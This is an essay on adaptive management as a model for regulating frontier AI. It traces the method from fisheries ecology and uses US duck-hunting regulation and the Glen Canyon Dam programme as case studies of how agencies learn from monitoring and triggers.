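# Adaptive Management as a Model for Regulating Frontier AI

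## What adaptive management is and why it is proposed for AI

Adaptive management is a method for making rules about something the rule-maker does not yet understand. Rule-makers write down what they are unsure of, choose an action that will help resolve it, observe the result and revise the rule accordingly. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and other living resources. More recently, legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed it, or something close to it, for AI.

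Proponents recommend adaptive management for AI because lawmakers have to write rules before they know what those rules will need to cover. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, which sorted AI systems into tiers by risk, in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. During the negotiations, developers released general-purpose models that other firms could build into almost any product, and these models did not fit the tiers. Legislators added provisions to cover them before approving the Act in 2024. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that legislators could do this only because the bill was still open, and that the Act might have been largely useless against the models if they had become widespread after it was enacted. Scholars of technology law call this tendency of technology to change faster than the law the pacing problem.

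### Origins in ecology

*Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978), the method's founding text, came out of two years of workshops linked to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. It attacked the way governments then assessed dams, pipelines and similar projects. An agency would design the project on economic grounds, then ask scientists to catalogue everything it might disturb. The catalogues were enormous, but they described a place only as it was during one short survey, which gave little indication of how it would respond to change.

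People have always dealt with the unknown by trial and error. Holling and colleagues thought this worked only if someone survived the trial to learn from it, the trial did no irreversible damage, and the experimenter was willing to start again. Large modern projects make all three conditions hard to meet. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear plant until they break, but they cannot test the whole plant that way. Even a reversible mistake may become permanent in practice once an agency has sunk its money and reputation into it. Holling and colleagues considered it a delusion for governments to wait until the uncertainty was gone, and wanted policies designed so that trial and error could work again.

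In practice, scientists, managers and interested parties alternated between workshops and research periods, building a simple computer model together and using it to compare policies. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979) counted about 30 trials of the approach since 1974 and stressed that monitoring had to continue after the decision. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist in Holling's group, then made the idea more precise in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). He treated each regulatory action as a deliberate experiment, whose value includes what the next decision-maker learns from it.

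### The cycle, step by step

The sockeye salmon fishery on the Fraser River in British Columbia shows how this works. Managers must decide how many fish to let past the boats to spawn. By the 1980s they had decades of records, which were consistent with two hypotheses. One was that the spawning stock was already about the right size. The other was that a much larger stock would produce much larger runs, worth as much as half a billion dollars to the fishing industry.

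The cycle starts with an objective that someone can measure, such as the value of the catch over many years. Then come the rival models, here the two stories about the stock, each with a prediction of what will happen if more fish spawn. The next step is to choose an action. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, set out the choice in a small table, where each number is the expected long-term value of a policy if the hypothesis at the head of the column is true:

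| Policy | Current stock is best | A larger stock is better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let more fish spawn, as an experiment | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If managers think the two hypotheses equally likely, the experiment is worth 1.25 on average, against 1.0 for the present rule. Its average value stays higher until they are two-thirds sure that the current stock is best. Walters and Holling did not think this arithmetic settled the matter, because a cautious official may look mainly at the 0.5 and decision theorists had no agreed procedure for turning such a table into public policy. The numbers also depend on how much weight future harvests are given, and anyone who cares little about them will see little point in the experiment.

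After acting, managers monitor: they count the fish that return. They then compare the count with what each model predicted, and shift their confidence towards the model that did better. The arithmetic for this is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the probability they gave to "current stock is best" before the count, the new probability is

*p*′ = *Lp* / [*Lp* + *L*′(1 − *p*)]

where *L* is the likelihood of the observed count if that hypothesis is true, and *L*′ its likelihood if the rival is true. Suppose managers began at 0.5 and the count was three times as likely under the rival. Then *p* falls to 0.25. Revision is the last step. Managers choose the next harvest limit using the new probability, and the cycle begins again. The written link between what monitoring shows and what the manager will do is a *decision rule*.

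Writing the predictions down beforehand matters because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. In 1974 Canada began a $300 million programme to increase its salmon, which it billed as experimental. Most of the early money went into large hatcheries. These did well at first, but then survival at sea collapsed for fish from several of them. The programme's biologists blamed a warm ocean. When critics replied that wild salmon in the same ocean had suffered no consistent decline, defenders suggested that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water. According to Walters and Holling, the only way to rule that out was to open more hatcheries later and see whether they declined in the same way, which would have taken about 25 years.

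### Active, passive and merely periodic

Walters and Holling describe trial and error as starting with more or less haphazard choices and keeping whatever works. *Passive* adaptive management is more disciplined, because managers pick the single best model, act as though it were true, and correct it as data arrive. In *active* adaptive management, they consider several models at once and choose an action partly to learn which one is right.

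Passive and active management can differ greatly. A passive manager on the Fraser River believes the current stock is best, so he holds spawning steady and counts the fish. Because both models predict much the same run at that level of spawning, the counts match his expectations each year, and he never finds out that the river could have supported a far bigger catch. An active manager lets many more fish spawn and accepts a smaller catch in the meantime.

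Walters calculated that the best policy was usually either to leave the harvest alone or to change it a lot. Small adjustments still annoy the fishing fleet, but their effects disappear in the natural noise, so managers learn almost nothing from them. Experimenting is more worthwhile when there are several similar stocks or lakes, because managers can try the new policy on some and keep the rest for comparison. Walters and Holling worked through a case with ten such units, in which a new policy would yield 1.2 if it succeeded and 0.5 if it failed. A manager who ignores the value of learning should adopt the policy only if the chance of failure is below about 29 per cent. One who counts that value should try it on all ten units up to a chance of about 45 per cent, and on progressively fewer beyond that. With a single, unique system, it is often better not to experiment.

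Periodic review requires less than any of these approaches except trial and error. A law can order a review every three years without specifying what to measure in the meantime or which findings would change the rule. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe the result in conservation: a programme is called adaptive, but nobody writes down alternative hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and years of data produce no learning. Ruhl and Fischman (2011), who studied US federal resource agencies, named the watered-down version "a/m-lite", which amounts to ad hoc contingency planning described in the vocabulary of the full method.

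### Triggers, loops of learning and capture

An *indicator* is a quantity that managers monitor and that a decision is supposed to depend on. A *trigger* is a value of that indicator, fixed in advance, at which managers must take a stated action. Walters's discussion of lake trout in the Great Lakes shows that a trigger works only if managers can act on it in time. The trout population can collapse suddenly because a parasite, the sea lamprey, keeps killing the fish efficiently even when they are scarce. One option is to let fishing grow until a collapse begins and then cut it back fast, which in principle gives a higher average catch than permanent caution. Existing monitoring could detect a collapse quickly, but a large tourist industry depended partly on the trout, and officials might need years of debate to agree on a cut.

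Learning can also change more than the choice of action, and Johnson and Pine distinguish three loops. *Single-loop learning* revises the action, as when managers lower a catch limit after a poor run. *Double-loop learning* revises goals and assumptions, as when managers who had been maximising the catch realise that people along the river care more about steady work. *Triple-loop learning* revises the institution that decides, for instance by moving control of the harvest to a different body. Johnson and Pine judge that most programmes achieve single-loop learning at best.

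Regular revision also increases the risk of *capture*, in which a rule-making or monitoring process comes to serve the interests of those it regulates or employs. An industry has one main chance to shape a fixed rule, but it can try to shape an annually revised rule every year, and it has even more opportunity if it supplies the data.

### The case for carrying it over to AI

Adaptive management had spread beyond ecology well before anyone applied it to AI. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, found that official bodies and experts had recommended it for drug warnings, financial regulation and social welfare programmes. The risk-governance organisation IRGC (2018) used the term "planned adaptive regulation" for similar efforts, such as approving medicines in stages and learning from evidence gathered after they reach the market.

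Most of the interest in adaptive management for AI concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that fit this description change every few months, and nobody can fully predict what the next ones will be able to do.

Some developers have written policies meant to cope with this. Anthropic published the first, called a *responsible scaling policy*, in 2023. Such a policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. On paper, these thresholds are triggers. The company runs *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether a model has reached one.

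Governments can learn on a small scale through a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised, time-limited trial in which a firm tests a product under relaxed or tailored rules. A sandbox resembles a management experiment if the regulator has decided what it wants to find out.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes the most direct appeal to adaptive management. It treats AI as a complex system, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody can predict by studying the parts separately. New abilities can appear abruptly as developers scale models up. One model's output ends up in the next model's training data, and a flaw in a widely used model spreads to the products built on it. Regulators therefore cannot forecast the risks well, so they need processes that respond to new information. They also need to act early, because when harm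 spreads exponentially, each delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of an early precaution often grows only linearly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Kolt and colleagues, however, disagree with the ecologists about triggers. They looked at four frameworks, from the United States, China and the EU, and found that none specified what information would trigger a change in the rules. They considered this a possible strength, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. Johnson and Pine, by contrast, list a missing decision rule among the reasons programmes collect data and learn nothing from them. Without any triggers, an official who would rather not act is also never required to. Kolt and colleagues are surely right that nobody can list in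 advance every finding that ought to change an AI rule, but a regulator can set a few triggers and keep its discretion for everything else.

In 2024, Reuel and Undheim drew on *adaptive governance*, a related tradition that is more concerned with institutions and participation than with experiments. They wanted standing government committees on AI that invite outside experts, scheduled revisions, and a quicker procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations. They acknowledged that speed might lead to shallow analysis and weak oversight, and that industry might capture the process. Their table contrasting adaptive with traditional governance has three entries: fast, dynamic, and open to many actors. A system could have all three qualities without ever testing a prediction, but their suggestion to begin with a few pilot measures, with feedback built in, is closer to adaptive management.

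*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for any emerging technology, because information is poor at first and the technology keeps changing. It builds on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a technology, with its own benefits and risks. It also warns that regulated parties may get round a rule or organise against it. This problem is greater for AI than for salmon management, where fishing fleets react to rules in these ways but the fish do not.

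In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich discuss the dispute over reopening the EU's AI Act before it had fully come into force. They think both sides were too certain. They recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour but neglected the boilers, which exploded. They also oppose waiting for certainty, because AI would then develop without direction from regulators. They argue that regulators should act, expect to be wrong about some things, and improve both the rules and the way they learn, which is close to triple-loop learning.

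These are good reasons to want revisable rules, but they are weaker evidence that regulators can produce them. The method's history bears on that question, yet the AI literature makes surprisingly little use of it. Kolt and colleagues cite environmental management in support of the principle but do not discuss how its programmes turned out. Reuel and Undheim cite only successes, in pandemic response and climate policy. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, but their essay does not discuss the agencies that spent decades trying to overcome that preference and seldom ran the experiments the theory called for. Johnson and Pine, who reserve the method for recurring decisions where data can reduce the uncertainty and managers have real control, attribute much of this failure to incentives. Officials take a risk when they admit that a rule is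 partly a guess and pay for monitoring that could prove it wrong, and most agencies do not reward them for it.

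## Duck hunting rules that are revised every year

Duck hunting in the United States is the most often cited example of a government agency running the whole cycle. Each year the US Fish and Wildlife Service, the federal agency responsible for migratory birds, decides how long the duck season may last and how many ducks a hunter may shoot in a day. Since 1995 it has based this decision on competing models of the duck population, a count of the birds and a written decision rule. It calls this system *adaptive harvest management*. Johnson and Pine rank it among the most technically sophisticated and longest-running programmes of its kind. Fred Johnson worked on the programme for the Service and is not a neutral judge, but outsiders can check much of what he says because the Service publishes its models and figures every year.

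### What hunting does to a duck population

A duck shot by a hunter in November might have died before spring anyway. Under the *additive* hypothesis, hunting deaths add to natural deaths, so every bird shot means one fewer in spring. Under the *compensatory* hypothesis, fewer of the remaining birds die of other causes when hunters thin the population, so the spring population ends up much the same.

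Managers also disagreed about how strongly duck reproduction depends on population density. If the dependence is strong, ducks in a crowded population raise few young and a depleted population recovers quickly. If it is weak, a depleted population recovers slowly.

Combining the two questions gives four models. The model with additive deaths and weakly density-dependent breeding leads to the most cautious hunting rules, and the one with compensatory deaths and strongly density-dependent breeding leads to the most generous. The other two fall in between. Johnson explained in *Adaptive Harvest Management*, the Service's report for the 2001 season, that this kind of uncertainty made the yearly decision more contentious. In 1995 the Service gave each model a probability, or weight, of 0.25. People who disagreed about biology could then accept the same procedure, because the calculation included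 each side's view and would give it more or less weight depending on how well it predicted the next count.

The models describe mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest and have usually been a good guide to how other duck species are doing.

### From a count to a hunting season

Every spring, crews in planes and helicopters count breeding ducks across northern North America. The core of the survey covers about 1.3 million square miles of Alaska, Canada and the north-central United States, and its estimates go back to 1955. Observers in the air miss some birds, so on the prairies ground crews recount a sample of the areas flown, and analysts correct the totals. The crews also count ponds, because mallards raise more young in wet years. Biologists put numbered bands on some ducks before the season, and hunters who shoot a banded bird can report it. Biologists use these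 reports to estimate the share of the population that hunters kill.

The Service then chooses from a short menu. It sets the outer limits for each of four *flyways*, the administrative regions based on the birds' main migration routes, and the states fix their own seasons within those limits. Boomer (2024), in *Adaptive Harvest Management*, the edition for the 2025 season, gave these options for the Mississippi Flyway:

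| Option | Season length | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share of adult male mallards shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% |

Some birds die even under the closed option because Canadians would go on hunting.

A computer works out which option is best for every combination of mallards and ponds. The objective is the largest total harvest over the long term, so shooting more birds this year is worthwhile only if it does not cost more birds later. In simplified form, the value *V* of having a population in state *x* is

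*V*(*x*) = max over *a* of Σ *w*ᵢ · Eᵢ[*h* + *V*(*x*′)]

where *a* is the option, *w*ᵢ the weight on model *i*, *h* this year's harvest and *x*′ the state of the population and ponds next year. The expectation Eᵢ averages over the weather and over the imperfect link between a season's rules and the number of birds shot. The method, stochastic dynamic programming, solves this for all states at once. The result is a grid that anyone can read. Part of the grid for 2025, which assumed a liberal season the year before, looked like this:

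| Breeding mallards | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 million | Closed | Closed | Restrictive |
| 4.5 million | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 5.0 million | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
| 5.5 million | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6.0 million | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

In spring 2024, the crews found 5.16 million ponds and 6.61 million mallards in the population used for this grid. Under the grid, those numbers led to a liberal season. Every boundary between two cells is a trigger, and the Service works out these triggers before any debate about a particular year.

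### How one count changes the next rule

Managers use the count to find where they are on the current grid and to change the weights from which they calculate the next one, but only the second use is learning.

In this invented example, managers give a weight of 0.5 to each of two models, one in which hunting deaths are compensatory and one in which they are additive. After this year's season, the first model predicts 8.0 million mallards next spring and the second predicts 6.5 million. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.7 million to allow for weather and counting error. The spring survey then finds 7.8 million.

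If the errors follow a normal curve, the likelihood of the count under each model is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *d* is the gap between count and prediction and *s* is the standard deviation. The first model missed by 0.2 million, which gives 0.96. The second missed by 1.3 million, which gives 0.18. Putting these into Bayes' theorem, the new weight on the first model is

0.96 × 0.5 / (0.96 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5) ≈ 0.84

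and the second falls to 0.16.

Suppose a liberal rule has a long-term value of 1.2 if the compensatory model is right and 0.6 if the additive model is right, while a moderate rule has values of 1.0 and 0.9. At equal weights, the moderate rule has the higher expected value, 0.95 compared with 0.90. The new weights raise the expected value of the liberal rule to about 1.10 and that of the moderate rule to about 0.98, so managers should switch to the liberal rule. The liberal rule is better whenever the weight on the compensatory model is above 0.6.

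The new weights are also the starting point for the following year. If the two predictions were the same again and the next count was 6.9 million, closer to the additive model, the weight on the compensatory model would drop from 0.84 to about 0.65. The liberal rule would stay in place, but another count like that would change it.

The first count was informative because the predictions were 1.5 million birds apart, about twice the standard deviation. If the additive model had predicted 7.7 million instead of 6.5 million, a count of 7.8 million would have moved the weights only from 0.50 to 0.49, and managers could have counted for decades without settling which model was better. Monitoring can distinguish hypotheses only if they disagree about what is measured and the measurement is precise enough to detect the difference. The choice of action also matters, as it did on the Fraser River.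 If managers closed the season, there would be almost no hunting deaths, so even a perfect count would do little to distinguish the models.

### What happened to the weights

The real weights moved faster than in the invented example. Johnson's report gives them for the programme's first years:

| Year | Additive deaths, strong density dependence | Additive deaths, weak density dependence | Compensatory deaths (both models) |
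|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1996 | 0.65 | 0.35 | under 0.001 |
| 1997 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 1998 | 0.61 | 0.39 | under 0.001 |
| 1999 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| 2000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| 2001 | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |

One year's count almost ruled out the idea that natural deaths fall to make up for hunting. The Service kept every model at a minimum weight of 0.00001 so that any could in principle recover.

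Johnson warned against taking these numbers at face value. The updating assumes that the best model stays the same or changes slowly. If the analysts leave out some source of uncertainty, the weights will move too quickly. The weights also only rank the models against one another, and a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it represents.

The caution was justified, because the weights changed a great deal when the Service later revised the models and recalculated the weights from 1995. By 2016 the additive hypothesis had 71 per cent of the weight, down from near certainty. Weakly density-dependent breeding had more than 99 per cent, whereas in 2001 the strong version had held 97 per cent. All four models had also underestimated how much the population would grow between 1998 and 1999, which suggested that they all lacked something important.

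In 2020 the Service replaced the four models with a single one, which uses surveys, bands and harvest records to jointly estimate how strong each effect is, with a margin of error. The programme established a way to make a decision every year while the old dispute about hunting continued, although it is often credited with settling that dispute.

### Thirty years of liberal seasons

The hunting rules have changed far less than the weights. Boomer reports that the Service has no experience with the restrictive or moderate option in its present form, because it has always chosen the liberal option for mid-continent mallards. This population ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million between 1992 and 2024, and the 2025 grid prescribes a liberal season for any count above 6 million, regardless of the number of ponds.

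That range may not hold for much longer. *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) estimates that there were 5.9 million mallards in the core survey area, 11 per cent fewer than in 2025 and 26 per cent below the long-term average. Crews counted 5.7 million there in 1993, two years before the programme began, and 10.8 million in 1999. The grid uses a slightly different area, which leaves out Alaska and adds three Great Lakes states, but the trend is still clear. Even so, the hunting website HuntingLife, citing the newest annual harvest report, reported that the Service will probably recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways for 2027–28. This is roughly consistent with the 2025 grid, where, with nearly 5 million ponds, the liberal option extends to somewhat below 5.5 million mallards.

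The Service may keep a rule unchanged because of the data, but doing so limits what it can learn. When hunters take about the same share of the birds every year, additive hunting deaths can look much like a somewhat higher natural death rate. Most of the variation in the record comes from before 1995, when federal rules went from liberal (1979–84) to moderate (1985–87) to restrictive (1988–93) for reasons unrelated to any experiment. The programme is passive adaptive management because the Service has not tightened or loosened a general duck season to learn from the result.

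In 2002 the Service made a smaller change, letting seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later under the moderate and liberal options. It made the change everywhere at once and predicted that the harvest rate of mid-continent mallards would rise by about 15 per cent. After two decades of band returns, the estimate was about 4 per cent. The Service corrected its prediction, but Boomer strongly cautions that a reliable answer would need an experiment that assigned the extension at random and left some areas unchanged for comparison.

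Rules for other ducks have changed more. The Service has a separate framework for scaup, a diving duck. It called for a moderate season when the survey found 4.99 million scaup in 2016, and a restrictive one when the survey found 4.07 million in 2024. The scaup season changed because the count did, but for the northern pintail, the framework itself changed. The old framework allowed one pintail a day for the 2017 season, after a count of 2.62 million. A new one, built on a new population model, allowed three a day for 2025, after a count of only 1.97 million. A system that learns must sometimes raise a limit even when there are fewer birds, because better knowledge can show that the old limit was too strict. If the new model is wrong, however, the higher limit will turn out to be a mistake.

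### Who changed the options and the objective

The menu of options has also changed, mostly through negotiation. Each flyway has a council of state wildlife agencies that advises the Service. In 2003, at the councils' request, the Service dropped a fifth, "very restrictive" option and agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. In 2008 it removed Alaska's birds from the definition of that population, so it had to lower the threshold. It first tried 5.25 million, but that made closures 70 per cent more frequent in simulations, so it settled on 4.75 million, which left the strategy's performance unchanged.

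Hunting rules in all four flyways at first depended on mid-continent mallards. The Atlantic council complained that droughts on the distant prairies could restrict hunting on the east coast (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2022). It also pointed out that the framework left out the many mallards breeding in the north-east. The Atlantic Flyway now bases its rules on four other kinds of waterfowl that breed in the east, and has a separate framework for eastern mallards.

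The Service had technical grounds for each change, so these episodes do not amount to regulatory capture. For example, the option it dropped was expected to produce about the same harvest as the restrictive one. Still, the people a rule governs can shape it through the menu of options and the thresholds as well as through the yearly decision.

The objective has influenced the seasons at least as much. In 2016 the Service still discounted the value of harvest if a season was likely to leave mid-continent mallards below 8.5 million, a figure based on the North American Waterfowl Management Plan, an international conservation plan for ducks and geese. This made the rules more cautious than they would have been if the Service had simply sought the largest long-term harvest. The Service had dropped the discount by the 2025 season. Boomer calculates that the present strategy should produce an average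 population of 7.79 million, which is below the old goal. The liberal seasons of recent years therefore result partly from a change in the Service's objective, as well as from what it has learned about ducks.

Johnson and Pine describe a deeper rethinking, which they count as double-loop learning. Managers realised that the largest sustainable harvest was a poor measure of what people valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it. They therefore re-examined the objective, the options and the models together. However, the official calculation for mid-continent mallards still maximises the number of birds shot over time.

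A new objective might not help much by itself, because season rules seem to have little effect on participation. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), the evidence shows that yearly adjustments to season lengths and bag limits do not change the number of hunters. The Service was arguing against having to write a full economic analysis every year, so it had a reason to play down the effect. The general seasons have also always been liberal, so hunters have had few large changes to react to.

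Hunting also does not appear to be the main influence on duck numbers. Scientists in the *Waterfowl Season Outlook* from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with close ties to hunters, attributed the recent decline to drought and wetland loss, and thought water on the prairies mattered far more than current harvests. If they are right, the Service has built its most careful learning process around regulating hunting, which affects duck numbers less than habitat does.

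The 2012 revision of the waterfowl plan called for managing harvest and habitat together. Johnson and Pine report that this has not happened. Different authorities run the harvest and habitat programmes, and they coordinate through informal networks without a shared decision rule. Officials have set up working groups and organisations to link the programmes, but nobody has reorganised the institutions themselves, so even waterfowl management has yet to achieve triple-loop learning.

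### Why the programme has lasted

The Service decides every year, so it can correct a mistaken season at the next one, and each season adds an observation to the record. It now decides in autumn for the following year's season, before the next spring's count, so it works with older information than it used to. Its simulations suggested that this would make little difference to the results. In August 2026 the Service also replaced the yearly federal rulemaking with a memorandum issued every three years, because final rules had been appearing only about a week before the season opened. It still applies new data to its decision frameworks every year, and will issue an updated memorandum sooner if a change is needed.

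The survey also predates the programme by forty years, and federal, state and provincial agencies have continued to pay for it. In 2011 the Service dropped three eastern survey areas because it had fewer aviation staff, although no management framework depended on them. The pandemic caused a larger gap by stopping the spring survey in 2020 and 2021, and the Service had to use its models' predictions instead. It could still set a season that way, but it could not use those predictions to test the models.

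Having only four options also helps, because analysts can estimate the effect of each and the states can see in advance what each would mean for them. But the options could be further apart. The expected harvest rates under the moderate and liberal seasons differ by less than two percentage points, and the uncertainty in each is about as large as the difference.

Above all, it is clear who decides. International treaties limit any species' season to 107 days between September and early March. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 authorizes the Secretary of the Interior to set seasons within those limits, and the Secretary has delegated that authority to the Service. The flyway councils help design the decision frameworks and make recommendations, but they cannot set the federal limits. Neither the councils nor the Service has recommended departing from a general duck framework's result since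 1995.

They made exceptions for pintails in 2002 and 2003, restricting hunting more than that species' framework required, because numbers had reached a record low. In 2004 they rewrote the framework to account for what had happened. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's 2026 procedure, officials can still tighten a season in an emergency if they explain why in the memorandum. To set a more generous season than the framework allows, they must first change the framework through a formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment.

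## Glen Canyon Dam and the river programmes that rarely experimented

The duck programme is an exception. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed the 25 efforts he had joined over 20 years to plan adaptive management for rivers, wetlands and coasts. Seven led to a large experiment, and he thought only two of those were well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners could not find a practical experiment to run. The remaining 16 either had disappeared without visible result or were still at the stage of refining models.

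Ten years later Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, put the number of attempts at about 100 and judged most of them failures. By failure he meant that nobody had ever started an experimental programme. He was judging whether managers ran a proper experiment, regardless of whether the fishery recovered or the policy they favoured worked.

Two other reviews found that few publications on adaptive management reported applying it. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate and colleagues, 2013) identified 1,336 articles through a database search, of which 61 claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. *Adaptive management* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2012) reviewed 187 papers from 2009 and found 15 that reported applying the method. Nine of the 15 reported success,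 but none compared the result with what another approach would have achieved. On average, the 15 papers described fewer than five of the method's eight components.

Combining these counts into one failure rate would be a mistake. Walters knew his cases firsthand, but they were only the ones he had worked on, and literature reviews miss agencies that never write up their work. Eight per cent of Walters's planning efforts and 24 per cent of Westgate's projects pass the strictest measure in each count, but neither figure measures how often the fish or the forests ended up better off.

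Glen Canyon Dam is one of the few places where managers did experiment, repeatedly and with a well-funded research programme. That makes it a good place to see what happens when experiments show that an expensive change is needed.

### A dam with competing purposes

Glen Canyon Dam stands on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs many of the large dams in the American West, finished it in 1963. Its reservoir, Lake Powell, stores water for dry years. Its hydropower brings in the most revenue when operators can release extra water at times of peak electricity demand.

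The dam nearly ended the river's yearly floods, and it traps the sand they used to carry. The river below it, once muddy and warm in summer, became clear and cold. Rafters began to lose the sandbars they camp on. The humpback chub, a native fish, now survives in only a few stretches of the canyon and its side streams. Rainbow trout, which are not native, did so well in the cold water that anglers came from around the world to catch them.

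In 1992 Congress ordered the Interior Department to run the dam in a way that protected the Grand Canyon. The law did not change water rights or set priorities for when the dam's purposes conflicted. In 1996 the department limited how far and how fast water releases could rise and fall during a day, and it set up an adaptive management programme to improve on that rule.

Susskind, Camacho and Schenk (2010), in *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon*, describe the work group at the centre of the programme. It had a chair, who represents the Secretary of the Interior, and 25 other members: five federal agencies, six tribes, Arizona's wildlife department, seven states, and two representatives each for environmental groups, recreation and the buyers of the dam's power. A research centre in the US Geological Survey does the monitoring. The group only advises the Secretary,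 who makes the decisions.

Members are supposed to look for consensus, but the chair can call a vote, and a motion then passes with a two-thirds majority. Nearly half the motions between March 2004 and May 2008 went to a vote. The power buyers had only two seats, but the states, which also wanted the dam to generate as much power as possible, usually sided with them, and the tribes sometimes did too. A motion against any sandbar-building floods in the 2005 fiscal year passed by 13 votes to 6.

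### Floods as experiments

Those floods are the programme's best-known experiments. Operators release much more water than usual for one to seven days, hoping to lift sand off the riverbed and deposit it along the banks. Interior ran large floods in 1996, 2004 and 2008, and some smaller ones within the turbines' capacity. Water above that capacity bypasses the turbines and generates no power, and the 2008 flood cost an estimated $4 million in lost power.

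In 1995, before the first flood, government scientists predicted in writing that with gentler daily releases, sand from the river's tributaries would collect on the bed for several years, giving an occasional flood plenty to build sandbars. Melis, Walters and Korman (2015), in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*, report that this prediction rested on wrong assumptions about how the river moves sand. The sand washed downstream instead, so a flood could build bars only if it came soon after a tributary had delivered a fresh supply.

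Interior wrote that finding into a standing protocol in 2012, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* explains. Storms wash sand down the Paria River, which joins the Colorado below the dam. Analysts estimate how much sand has arrived since July, and if there is enough, Interior may release a flood in October or November. It has a second opportunity in spring. The protocol has an indicator, a threshold and an action, and takes this form because monitoring proved an earlier prediction wrong. Holling and Walters had hoped for this kind of revision, though it came 16 years after the first large flood.

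The word "may" also weakens the protocol, because reaching the sand threshold does not automatically trigger action. When the sand reaches that level, officials consult the tribes and the programme's other members, check the river's condition and make a technical recommendation. The Interior Department then makes the final decision, which can be no.

The benefits of each flood are also temporary. Photographs of one sandbar show that the March 2008 flood built it up and the river wore it down over the next eight months. Interior would therefore have to keep holding floods, and giving up hydropower, indefinitely.

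### Why the chub recovered

The evidence about fish is harder to interpret. The Geological Survey estimated that the chub population grew by half between 2001 and 2008, after falling through the 1990s, but several things had changed in that time. Interior had released floods and had tried low, steady summer flows in 2000. Crews had removed non-native fish from the canyon. Drought had also lowered Lake Powell, so warmer water from near the surface passed through the dam.

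The Geological Survey suggested in 2006 that the steady flows of 2000 might have helped. Later modelling by the Fish and Wildlife Service found that young chub had begun to survive in greater numbers at least four years before those flows took place. Melis and colleagues sorted the record by the two conditions they considered most important:

| | Few trout near the main chub population | Many trout near it |
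|---|---|---|
| Colder river | Chub did poorly (1991–93) | Chub did poorly (1994–99) |
| Warmer river | Chub did better (2003–09) | No data |

The top row suggests that having fewer trout is not enough while the river is cold. The empty cell, for a warm river full of trout, matters more for policy. If chub also do well in those conditions, removing trout is a waste of money, and if they do not, it may be essential. The warm years were an accident of drought. An active programme would have tried to create the missing conditions, but Interior had no easy way to do it. Engineers had once proposed equipment that would let the dam draw warm water from the reservoir, but nobody built it. The models predicted that warming would help the chub and also the non-native fish that eat them or compete with them.

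A cheaper experiment shows the value of a written prediction. Many river insects lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the water drops. From May to August in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, Reclamation held releases steady at weekends to keep the eggs wet. Scientists expected more midges, an important food for fish. After three summers there were no more midges than before, but caddisflies had become more abundant and anglers were catching more trout. Researchers and the federal agency that sells the dam's power had designed the weekend flows to keep the cost to hydropower low, which probably helped the flows to continue.

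### Triggers that officials could decline

Interior held autumn floods in 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. The next flood was in April 2023, when Interior released water for three days at up to 39,500 cubic feet per second. In autumn 2025 there was enough sand for another, but according to the Bureau of Reclamation (2025), operational constraints and a government shutdown prevented it. Bureau of Reclamation (2026) slides from February 2026 show that the sand had also reached the threshold for a spring flood.

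By then drought had created a different problem. Smallmouth bass, which eat young chub, live near the surface of Lake Powell. As the reservoir falls, the surface gets closer to the turbine intakes, so more bass pass through the dam into a river that is now warm enough for them to breed in. In 2024 Interior approved cool mix flows, in which operators release cold water through outlets about 100 feet below the intakes. This water bypasses the turbines, but the total released each month and year stays the same. In 2025 the trigger was an average river temperature above 60°F for three days in a row at a chosen point downstream.

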